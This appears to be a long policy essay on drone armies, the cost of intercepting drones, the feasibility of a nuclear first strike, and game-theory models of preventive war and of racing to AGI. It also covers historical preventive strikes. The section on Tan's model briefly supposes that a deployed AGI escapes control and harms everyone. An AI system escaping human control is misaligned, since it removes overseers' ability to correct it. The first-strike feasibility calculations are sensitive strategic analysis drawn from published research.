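Geography strongly affected the results. Marines on Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, could cover one another's positions and had ample defences against the first two of the three attacks on them. On Mindanao in the Philippines, the air bases were about 100 miles apart, and the teams didn't have enough short-range defences for all of them. Spreading out makes a force harder to destroy with one attack, as Hughes's equation suggests, but each site then needs its own defences. CNAS expected that most drone strikes would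 suppress American forces rather than destroy them, and that there would eventually be more Chinese drones than the defences could stop. China's side couldn't adapt to the teams' plans, and three teams are too few to estimate how often a defence would hold.

*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) uses a calculation rather than a war game to estimate that a raid by 100 one-way drones and 50 cruise missiles would damage about 10 ships in an invasion fleet. The drones alone would hit only two or three. In the combined raid, the cheap drones use up the ships' interceptors and the crews' attention, so more of the missiles get through. China has more than 140 major warships, so damaging that many might take a dozen or more such raids, though each raid should leave the fleet with fewer interceptors for the next.

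Their proposal uses tens of thousands of drones in the air and the water to stop an invasion before it gets off the beaches. Taiwan can use small, cheap drones because the fighting would come to it, while American drones based elsewhere would need longer range, so they would be more expensive and there would be fewer of them. Any drone army that tried to conquer a distant rival would also need longer-range drones, or ships and aircraft to carry small ones, while the defender could rely on small drones. The $30 billion that would pay for 10 million small attack drones would buy only about 860,000 of the longer-range Shahed type.

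Underwater drones did less well. According to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, a two-day war game in November 2025 found that large numbers of long-range submarine drones would be useful in a war over Taiwan but not decisive. They were promising for surveillance before a war and for attacks in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow water of the Taiwan Strait.

Two CSIS war games show why the number of runs matters, although neither was about drones. CSIS played a Chinese invasion 24 times, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that both sides took heavy losses and long-range missiles quickly ran out. CSIS also played a blockade 26 times. In *Report Launch*, CSIS researchers describe how some teams escalated to a high level of violence while others found a way to limit it. A single game might have shown only one of these outcomes.

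The best-known claim about classified war games is Pete Hegseth's remark in November 2024, before he became defense secretary, that "we lose every time" in Pentagon games against China. Taipei Times (2025) quotes it while relaying a New York Times editorial about the Overmatch brief, a secret Pentagon assessment that warned that China could destroy American forces and that the United States relied too much on expensive, vulnerable weapons. Hegseth's remark can't be literally true if the Air Force won its 2020 game. It is also the hardest claim to use, because outsiders don't know the games' design and assumptions and so can't tell whether drones had anything to do with the losses.

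The largest swarm in any of these games had about 1,000 drones, so an army of 10 million would be 10,000 times as large. At that scale the defender might run out of interceptors on the first day, or the attacker might be unable to launch, supply and coordinate more than a small part of its force.

### What it costs to stop a drone

In Hughes's terms, the defender needs to add interceptions more cheaply than the attacker can add shots. It usually can't do that with missiles. CNAS lists the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, at $480,000. Guns are much cheaper to fire. A 20-millimetre round costs $80, and the Army's fastest-firing gun for this job fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, so a two-second burst costs about $8,000 to $12,000. But guns have a short range, and each can protect only a small area.

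Interceptor drones are making defence affordable against larger, long-range attack drones, but it remains expensive against the small ones that dominate the front in Ukraine. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that one interceptor, the Surveyor, costs about $15,000 and has brought down thousands of Russia's Shahed-type drones. Even if each kill took two Surveyors, the defender would spend $30,000 to destroy a drone worth about $35,000. But two Surveyors would cost ten times as much as a $3,000 attack drone.

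Some published comparisons exaggerate the defender's cost disadvantage. Davis compares the SM-3, a naval interceptor that costs over $15 million, with Houthi drones worth $20,000 at most. The SM-3 is part of a system for stopping ballistic missiles, so a ship's crew would not normally use it on a drone.

A defender may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. The US Army bought only 172 Coyote interceptors in 2022 and 203 in 2023. In October 2026, Stacie Pettyjohn and Philip Sheers of CNAS warned that if full-scale war with a rebuilt Iran resumed soon, American and allied forces would run out of their main missile interceptors in days. A state that could automate drone production could probably also automate interceptor production, so a rival with its own automated factories would be much better prepared than today's armies.

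Successes against small raids don't show what would happen in a large one. From October 2023 to February 2024, an American brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones that militias had fired at its bases in the Middle East. Its soldiers did well, given that most weren't air defence specialists and they had between 30 seconds and two minutes for each decision. But the drones usually came one or two at a time, and the largest attack was five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. The soldiers couldn't have handled 1,000 at once by hand. CNAS thinks only AI could assign weapons to targets quickly enough in such an attack, so better AI would help defenders as well as attackers.

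Jamming costs little per drone, but an enemy can adapt to it quickly, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam, and a drone that chooses its own targets may not need a radio link. A drone army could therefore be harder to jam than today's drones, at least after it has received its orders.

In theory, lasers and microwaves solve the cost problem because they use electricity instead of missiles. The United States spent $3.3 billion on them over ten years without getting any system into full operation. Soldiers who tried four laser vehicles in the Middle East in 2024 found them cumbersome and ineffective. A laser has to stay on one drone for a while before it can turn to the next. A microwave weapon can disable many drones at once, which would make it the best answer to a swarm. But it works only at very short range, and CNAS expects China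 to shield some of its drones against it. An American microwave system did well in one test in the Philippines in May 2025.

Defenders can also reduce damage by hardening buildings, hiding equipment and building decoys. These measures work against any number of drones and don't run out. Russia's losses in Spider's Web suggest that a defender with 50 aircraft might do better to put them under concrete than to buy more interceptors.

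### What a disarming strike would require

To remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, a drone army would have to disable the rival's silos, mobile launchers, submarines and command system at almost the same time, since an attack on one would alert the others.

Silos are the easiest to find, because satellites can see them, and among the hardest to destroy. They are designed to survive a nearby nuclear explosion and have steel and concrete lids that weigh around 100 tons. A small drone's warhead is far too light to destroy one. The attacker would need large precision weapons or nuclear warheads, so drones would at most help with the attack.

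Slow drones would also give warning. The Shahed-136 flies at about 115 miles an hour and would take nearly nine hours to reach a silo field 1,000 miles inside a country. A ballistic missile crosses the world in about half an hour. A government that saw a million drones cross its border would have hours to decide whether to launch its missiles before the drones arrived. The attacker could avoid this by smuggling drones in beforehand, but the more it smuggled in, the more likely it is that someone would find them.

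Russia's published nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without a nuclear response, so the threat is not automatic. But a drone army's attack might threaten to disarm Russia, which those raids did not.

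Mobile launchers are easier to damage but harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties in search of Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and no one could later confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. A drone army would have a much better chance than those pilots, because it could keep thousands of cameras over the roads day and night. But the country it was searching could shoot at the drones, build decoys and hide launchers in tunnels. Moving the drones into place would also look like the start of an attack.

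Near-perfect results might still not be good enough. Russia has roughly 200 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.97 per cent chance against each. In practice the failures would probably come together, because the same kind of decoy or tunnel would fool the AI repeatedly. That would raise the chance of complete success above 13 per cent, but it would also raise the chance that dozens of launchers survived.

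Submarines are the hardest targets in a first strike. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, it would cover about 80 square kilometres, and about 4.6 million drones could cover all the world's oceans. That is less than half of a 10-million-drone army. But if the range were only 1 kilometre, the number would rise to about 115 million. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a drone that found a submarine would have trouble reporting it. Its battery would also run down, and the submarine's navy could destroy the drones or distract them with decoys. An attacker might do better to follow submarines as they leave port, but it would have to keep track of every one.

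An American ballistic missile submarine typically carries about 90 warheads. If one submarine survived and the attacker's missile defences stopped 90 per cent of its warheads, about nine would get through.

Nuclear states have prepared since the Cold War for attacks on their command systems that would leave nobody able to order a launch. American commanders can send orders from aircraft, British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. AI might find weaknesses in such systems, especially through cyberattacks, but an attacker couldn't test a cyberattack on them without risking its discovery. An attack that cut off only some commanders could lead the others to assume that a nuclear war had begun.

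### Whether AI could make it possible

Several researchers think nuclear forces are less secure than most people assume. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy had made silos easier to destroy and that better sensors were making hidden forces easier to find. They calculated that an American land-based warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent, and a submarine-launched warhead's from 9 to 80 per cent. Two warheads with an 80 per cent chance each would destroy a silo 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attack on China's roughly 320 new silos would leave about 13 missiles, if every silo held one and China didn't launch before the warheads arrived.

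Lieber and Press also modelled the hunt for mobile missiles in North Korea and found that radar satellites and drones could watch much of its road network. North Korea is small and has weak air defences, so the result applies less to Russia or China. A 2015 historical article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green supports part of their case. It showed that the United States had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War much better than the public knew, which suggests that a force may be less safe than it looks to outsiders.

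Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, that AI could improve intelligence and targeting, but they doubt that it could make a state confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. Rivals could respond with decoys, concealment and more weapons, and missile defences still face severe physical limits. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will be useful for deception as well as detection. If a state knows how its enemy's AI recognises launchers, it can use its own AI to design decoys that the enemy's AI will mistake for them.

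Lieber and Press show that some arsenals, especially small ones, are becoming easier to destroy. Their critics mostly argue that a large and varied arsenal would keep enough weapons to retaliate, and both claims can be true. None of them has studied AI as capable as the kind Amodei describes, which might find methods that nobody has thought of. But even a very intelligent system needs sensor data to locate a submarine, and however well it planned, it could not rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy.

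AI could also weaken deterrence without finding the missiles. Geist and Andrew Lohn asked experts about this at workshops for the 2018 RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The experts disagreed about what AI would be able to do, but Geist and Lohn concluded that a state might feel threatened if it merely believed a rival's AI could find its weapons. It could then build more warheads, send more submarines to sea or prepare to launch at the first warning. Each of these would make a disarming strike harder, but a policy of launching on warning would also make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

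## Game theory: when striking an unseen rival would pay

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. Game theorists who study war therefore ask what stops them from making the deal. The same question applies to drone armies, because a state that had one could probably get a lot out of a weaker rival just by threatening it.

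### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example in which two players have to divide $100. Either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split between $31 and $69. An unequal contest also leaves room for a deal. If one player had a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth an average of $70 to that player and would lose the other $10, so the weaker player should accept even a very bad offer.

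The deal can fail if the players disagree about the odds. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but both have reasons to mislead. A weak state can get better terms by pretending to be strong. A strong state may have trouble proving its strength, because if it showed a rival how its drones get through jamming, the rival would change its jammers.

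Fearon traces preventive war to the other main obstacle, commitment. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer its rival concessions now and later. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep making them.

Suppose the dispute is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the leader would win with 90 per cent probability today but only 50 per cent in a few years, after its rival has caught up. War today is worth 80 to the leader. Later, the rival could get 40 by fighting, so it will let the leader keep at most 60. The rival would promise the leader 80 for good to avoid a war today, which would leave it with nothing on average. But it will soon be strong enough to break that promise, so the leader does better to attack. In general, the leader attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the dispute, exceeds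 the combined cost of the war. Here the fall is worth 40 and the war costs 20. The example leaves out concessions the rival could make before it catches up. If catching up takes decades, those concessions could be large enough to keep the peace.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause pre-emptive attacks in much the same way. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, whoever attacks first wins it 80 per cent of the time, and each side loses 20 by fighting. An even split gives each side 50, while a war leaves only 60 between them. But attacking first is worth 60 to the attacker, so neither side can trust the other to keep to the split.

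Nuclear weapons change these calculations. If retaliation would do the leader ten times as much harm as the dispute is worth, no fall in its chance of winning could justify an attack. The commitment problem is therefore a reason to strike only if the leader can expect to escape most of the retaliation.

Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state may have to spend heavily for decades to deter its rival, and at some point a war that removes the threat may look cheaper. A drone race could be expensive in this way, since both sides would have to keep replacing outdated machines. Here too, war is the better choice only if the war itself is cheap.

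Better information doesn't always prevent war either. In Powell's reading, Britain became more willing to fight before going to war in 1939 because it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. A leading state that got a clear view of a rival's AI programme might be reassured, or might decide that it had to act.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war. The argument is sound if both states can see the shift in power coming. In most models they can, but in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on commitment problems, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in that model, but fewer than in older models.

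That result probably lowers the risk for AI, whose military effects are very hard to forecast. A state that isn't sure its lead will disappear has less reason to fight over it. But AI companies know more about their next model than foreign governments do, so one side may be much more uncertain than the other.

### A rival that may be arming in secret

In the example of the leader and its rival, the balance of power shifts no matter what either state does. In practice, a state usually becomes stronger because it decided to build something. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes that decision in the game, so its model is the closest to the case of a leader facing hidden AI.

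The game has two players, a target and a deterrer. In a drone race, the target would be the lagging state and the deterrer would be the leader. The target decides whether to invest in new military capabilities, which take time to arrive. Before they do, the deterrer may or may not notice the investment, and it chooses between attacking and continuing peacefully. If it doesn't attack, any capabilities the target paid for arrive, and the two bargain again under the resulting balance of power.

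War can happen only if arming is worth the cost to the target. According to the online appendix, which Debs and Monteiro (2016) corrected two years after the article appeared, arming isn't worth it if δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k. Here w(1) and w(0) are what the target would expect from a war with and without the new capabilities, k is their cost, and δ discounts later benefits. The leader must also stand to lose more from the shift in power than from a preventive war, or it would accept the shift. Finally, the leader must be unable to see the arming reliably.

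A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows why visibility matters so much. Attacking lowers the leader's payoff by 20 and always works. Arming lowers the rival's payoff by 5.

| | Leader waits | Leader attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rival doesn't arm | Leader 0, rival 0 | Leader −20, rival −30 |
| Rival arms | Leader −100, rival +95 | Leader −20, rival −35 |

If the leader can see everything, it attacks whenever the rival arms, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. The rival knows this and doesn't arm, so there is no war. Debs and Monteiro also find in their full model that, with perfect transparency, the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop the rival from arming, and nobody has to carry it out.

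Now suppose the leader notices arming only 70 per cent of the time. If it attacked only when it noticed arming, then arming would be worth 4 to the rival on average (a 70 per cent chance of losing 35 and a 30 per cent chance of gaining 95). The rival would be tempted to arm in secret, hoping to finish the weapon before the leader noticed. But if the leader attacked even when it saw nothing, the rival would gain nothing from arming and so wouldn't arm, and then the leader would have no reason to attack.

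In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The rival arms about 45 per cent of the time, and a leader that has noticed nothing attacks about 44 per cent of the time. When it attacks, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has armed, so four out of five of these attacks are mistakes. Attacking is still rational because the leader loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it waits and the rival has an undetected weapon. At a 20 per cent chance, the two choices are equally good.

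Mistaken attacks become more frequent when the leader loses less by going to war. If an attack loses it 10 instead of 20, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough for it to attack. The rival then arms less often, about 27 per cent of the time, but the overall chance of a war against a rival that hasn't armed rises from 24 to 32 per cent. A drone army that let a state attack without risking its soldiers could have this effect. The political scientist David Lake, who replied to the article on the blog Duck of Minerva, also lists low losses from war and the deterrer's uncertainty among the things that make war more likely in the original model. He disagrees with the article about how well such models explain its main case, the Iraq War of 2003.

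Small improvements in detection can make a large difference. In this example, once the leader detects arming at least 73 per cent of the time, arming is no longer worthwhile and the mistaken wars stop too. This is a decent argument for inspections, which could benefit even the state being inspected.

The peaceful version of the game fits drone factories fairly well, because a plant that makes millions of drones is large and slow to build. It fits AI much less well, because a better training method might take effect within months and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. The leader could therefore deter its rival from building factories but not from improving the software.

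The table also assumes that an attack always works and that the rival's revenge can't lower the leader's payoff by more than 20. Neither assumption is safe if the rival has nuclear weapons.

### What the prize would have to be worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for a nuclear first strike, which he uses as a contrast to the race for AGI. The attacker gains a prize V if it destroys all of the rival's means of retaliation, which happens with probability p. Otherwise it suffers a loss D from retaliation. The attack costs I either way. The strike pays if pV − (1 − p)D − I is greater than zero, so the prize has to exceed

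(I + (1 − p)D) / p

The units don't matter, only the proportions. With I = 5, the prize has to be worth at least this much:

| Chance of complete success | Retaliation would cost 100 | Retaliation would cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 6 | 15 |
| 90 per cent | 17 | 117 |
| 50 per cent | 110 | 1,010 |
| 36 per cent | about 190 | about 1,800 |

At 90 per cent, a prize worth about a sixth of what retaliation would destroy justifies the strike, but at 50 per cent the prize has to be worth more than all of it. It is hard to think of a prize that large if retaliation means losing most of a country's cities.

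The last row describes a strike on a rival with 20 sites, where the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each site, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all 20 is only about 36 per cent (0.95^20). An attacker with several rivals must succeed against all of them. If three strikes each have a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 73 per cent, which raises the required prize from 17 to 44 when the loss from retaliation is 100.

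The failures would probably occur together, though, as in the hunt for mobile launchers. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a common fault saves all 20 sites, and that otherwise the attacker has about a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling any single site is still 95 per cent, but the chance of disabling all 20 rises to about 78 per cent, and the required prize falls from about 190 to 35.

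The common fault makes the strike look better, but one site survives on average with or without it. If failures are independent, more than four or five sites almost never survive, but with the common fault there is a 4 per cent chance that all 20 do. The formula counts one surviving site as the same loss as 20. That may be roughly right for nuclear submarines, since one can destroy many cities, but for most other weapons it makes the common fault look less dangerous than it is.

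The formula also gives waiting a value of zero, but a leader in a drone race may expect to lose W by letting the rival catch up. The required prize then falls to (I + (1 − p)D − W) / p. With an even chance of success and a loss of 100 from retaliation, a feared loss of 40 from waiting lowers the required prize from 110 to 30. A feared loss of 55 lowers it to zero, so fear of falling behind can justify a strike even when there is no prize.

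But a leader with nuclear weapons still has them if it falls behind in drones. If nuclear deterrence still works, it makes a strike very dangerous and protects a leader that has lost its lead, so D is large and W should be fairly small. If AI has made nuclear forces easy to destroy, the leader has less to fear from retaliation, but its own deterrent is also weaker, so it has more to fear from waiting. The case for striking is strongest if the leader can destroy the rival's nuclear forces now and expects the rival to be able to destroy the leader's later.

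### What an alarm or a silence is worth

All these calculations need a value for p, and p depends partly on things the attacker can't see. A strike that destroys every known site still fails if the rival can retaliate from a hidden one.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rivals are hiding a dangerous capability. The leader's intelligence service raises an alarm for 70 per cent of those 100 and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of the other 900. It will raise 70 correct alarms and 90 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a rival is hiding something from 10 per cent to 44 per cent, so a leader that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more often than right. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, since 30 of the remaining 840 rivals are hiding something.

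A four per cent chance might be acceptable for an ordinary risk, but the prize needed to justify a strike grows with the damage retaliation would do. Suppose the leader is certain to destroy everything it knows about, so the only danger is a hidden force that can retaliate. With the same intelligence in each case, a strike after a silence requires a prize of about 9 if the loss from retaliation would be 100, 42 if it would be 1,000, and about 376 if it would be 10,000.

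More searches help if they are independent. Each one that finds nothing cuts the odds of a hidden force to a third of what they were, so after five the chance is about 1 in 2,200, and the required prize falls to about 10 even if the loss from retaliation is 10,000. But a fifth satellite won't see into a tunnel that four satellites have missed. The rival will also hide its forces where it thinks the leader can't search. A detection rate based on an intelligence service's past successes is probably too high for a rival that has studied those successes.

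An alarm about a rival's hidden capability is a reason to attack soon if the capability is still under construction, as in Debs and Monteiro's game, but a reason not to attack if it is ready for use, because the rival can use it to strike back. A leader might know that a rival had trained a powerful model without knowing whether the model was already running the rival's defences, and the same evidence would then support both conclusions.

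### Whether a race to AGI has a second strike

Tan argues that AGI removes the restraint that retaliation imposes in a nuclear standoff. His main model is about deploying AGI too early, not attacking a rival. Two states race to deploy it. Deployment has a cost, I. With probability q, the AI is safe and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize, V. With probability 1 − q, it escapes control and both states suffer a catastrophe, D, whichever of them deployed it.

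The first state expects qV − (1 − q)D − I, and the second expects −(1 − q)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − q)D, appears in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them, and a state does better by being first whenever V exceeds I/q. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

With I = 5, D = 100 and an even chance that the AI is safe, the gap runs from 10 to 110. If the prize is 50, the state that deploys expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so each would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects a loss either way. A larger catastrophe widens the gap without making either state more careful. The danger grows if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, because each can then justify deploying first as a way to reduce the risk to everyone.

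The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If both states wait, neither loses anything. Suppose a state with the numbers above thinks its rival will deploy with probability r. Its average loss from waiting is then 50r, which is less than 30 as long as r is below 60 per cent. Tan says he models a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before the race starts and found that restraint can be stable if the danger is greater than the gain from being first. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends largely on whether governments think they can still stop each other.

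His claim about a second strike is weaker. He writes that there is no credible threat of one in the AGI race, because a safe AGI would give its owner absolute domination in every field. He assumes this domination in his model and doesn't show how it would come about. The day after one state deployed AGI, its rival would still have its missiles and submarines. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. An AI that can do all the work of a defence ministry doesn't necessarily meet them.

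The growth models give another reason for doubt, since they imply that a state with AGI would still need years to build a very large robot economy. During those years, a rival could use its existing weapons, build more, or copy the AI. AGI alone doesn't remove the rival's second-strike capability, though that capability might eventually disappear if the AI found reliable ways to locate submarines and block launches.

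Shared catastrophe also differs from retaliation, because a state suffers from a rival's unsafe AI whether or not it deployed its own, but avoids nuclear retaliation if it doesn't strike. The cancellation in Tan's model therefore can't carry over to the decision to attack, where D belongs on the attacker's side of the comparison, as it does in Tan's own nuclear formula.

Tan also appears to disagree with Debs and Monteiro about transparency. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but to cause a sprint near the end, because a state that can see its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state that sees its rival arming can stop it by force before the weapons arrive, whereas in Tan's it can only try to reach AGI first. Monitoring would probably deter the last sprint if a state could sabotage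 or attack a rival's AI project without ruinous retaliation; otherwise, Tan's warning is more persuasive.

One of his remedies is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the first state would wait as long as is best for both only if the second state received about 48 per cent of the prize. That is a very generous offer, and the second state would have to believe that a victorious rival would honour it.

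### How a leader might show restraint

Patell, of GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote their paper about this kind of promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to protect the United States itself, since a rival that expects to be trampled might start a preventive war.

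In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether its behaviour changes the amount.

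| Signal | When the leader pays |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does afterwards |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its promise |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would leave either of them 20 worse off. The aggressive leader would pay up to 120 to be trusted, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate. The restrained leader would pay at most 20. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so paying doesn't show that a leader is restrained. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

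Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces, because even an aggressive one would keep the promise. But it is hard to find a penalty of 100 that would still hurt a state that has just become dominant. Foreign governments would have little power to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States had gained from it.

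A reducible cost could be a form of escrow. The United States might keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This would be better than handing over money because the United States could leave the chips there indefinitely and still benefit from them. But the United States might capture the chips at the start of the attack, and Patell and Guest accept that the arrangement is far from anything a government would consider today.

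They also discuss ways of making an attack physically difficult. One is the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. The rival would have to be sure that the restriction was real, that it covered most of the leader's arsenal, and that the leader couldn't set the weapons off by faking an attack on itself. A geographical limit would be easier to check, because it depends only on where a drone is and not on who started the war. But a state able to update the software of 10 million drones overnight could remove the limit just as quickly, unless it was built into the hardware and inspectors could examine it.

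The United States could take smaller steps soon, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, or giving Congress more control over first strikes. A 2014 bill that attempted to give Congress more control defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A drone army's attack could fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers on the battlefield and be over in two days. Public measures like these also carry a risk, because if a government suddenly announces strict rules for AI-designed weapons, its rivals may think it already has such weapons.

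Even a sincere promise can fail because governments change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival keeps the peace only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate a 20 per cent chance. The same fraction applied earlier, when the leader had to decide whether to attack a rival that might be arming in secret. The rival tolerates more risk when a preventive war would be more destructive, so nuclear weapons reduce how much reassurance the leader must provide.

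Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would be very hard to achieve if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would use it. If the rival puts each at 60 per cent, given the ones before it, the chance that the United States gains the advantage and uses it is about 22 per cent, just above what the rival will tolerate. A modest signal that lowers the last estimate to 50 per cent reduces the overall chance to 18 per cent. A rival that expects the lead to be temporary also needs to trust a promise of restraint only until it catches up. Under these conditions, imperfect measures could help a good deal.

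Reassurance can conflict with deterrence, though. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the rival refrains from arming because it believes the leader would attack if it armed. If the leader completely ruled out a first strike, the rival could arm without fear. The leader therefore has to convince the rival that it will attack if the rival arms, but not otherwise. The assurance that it won't attack an unarmed rival is believable only if the leader can tell whether the rival has armed. If the leader can't see into the rival's AI programme, the rival may expect an attack even if it has done nothing, and the rival's promise not to arm is worth less to both states.

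## Past preventive attacks and what can be seen of a rival's AI

Several governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and a few have done so. These cases are the best available evidence on whether a state can find and destroy a capability that a rival is still building, although most of the targets were much weaker than the rivals a leader in a drone race would worry about.

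In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps cover every known occasion from 1941 to 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They count an operation as an attack if a state used force against a facility linked to a weapons programme to delay development of the bomb. *Attacking the Atom*, a follow-up by Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, many of them repeat attacks on the same sites, such as the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany. The attacks that Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* hit the programmes of only four countries without the bomb: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

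Fuhrmann and Kreps found in their statistical analysis that attacks and serious plans for them were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policies diverged. Another team re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure for past conflict. That rules out a slip in the calculation, but it doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

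They also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation deterred attackers, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so none could have destroyed the attacker's cities in reply. Fuhrmann also writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. He lists only one attack on a nuclear site in a state that already had the bomb. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, during a war, and missed.

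The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb. A government is most likely to cause a delay if it strikes that early, but that is also when it has the least evidence that it needs to strike.

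One count lists only two peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes by 2012, both by Israel, which is far too few to calculate a success rate. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* uses a newer dataset, covering 1942 to 2023, and finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have become more common.

### Strikes that Washington rejected

In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bomb "nests" in a week. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

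Truman's government had moral objections to a preventive war and also doubted that one would work. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Western Europe. The United States had a near-monopoly on atomic weapons but could not safely strike first, because the Soviet Union had a large conventional army.

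American intelligence had also badly misjudged the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft detected the fallout a few days later. On 20 September the CIA, whose analysts evidently hadn't heard about the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

In 1963 President Kennedy considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about cooperating against the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather see a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

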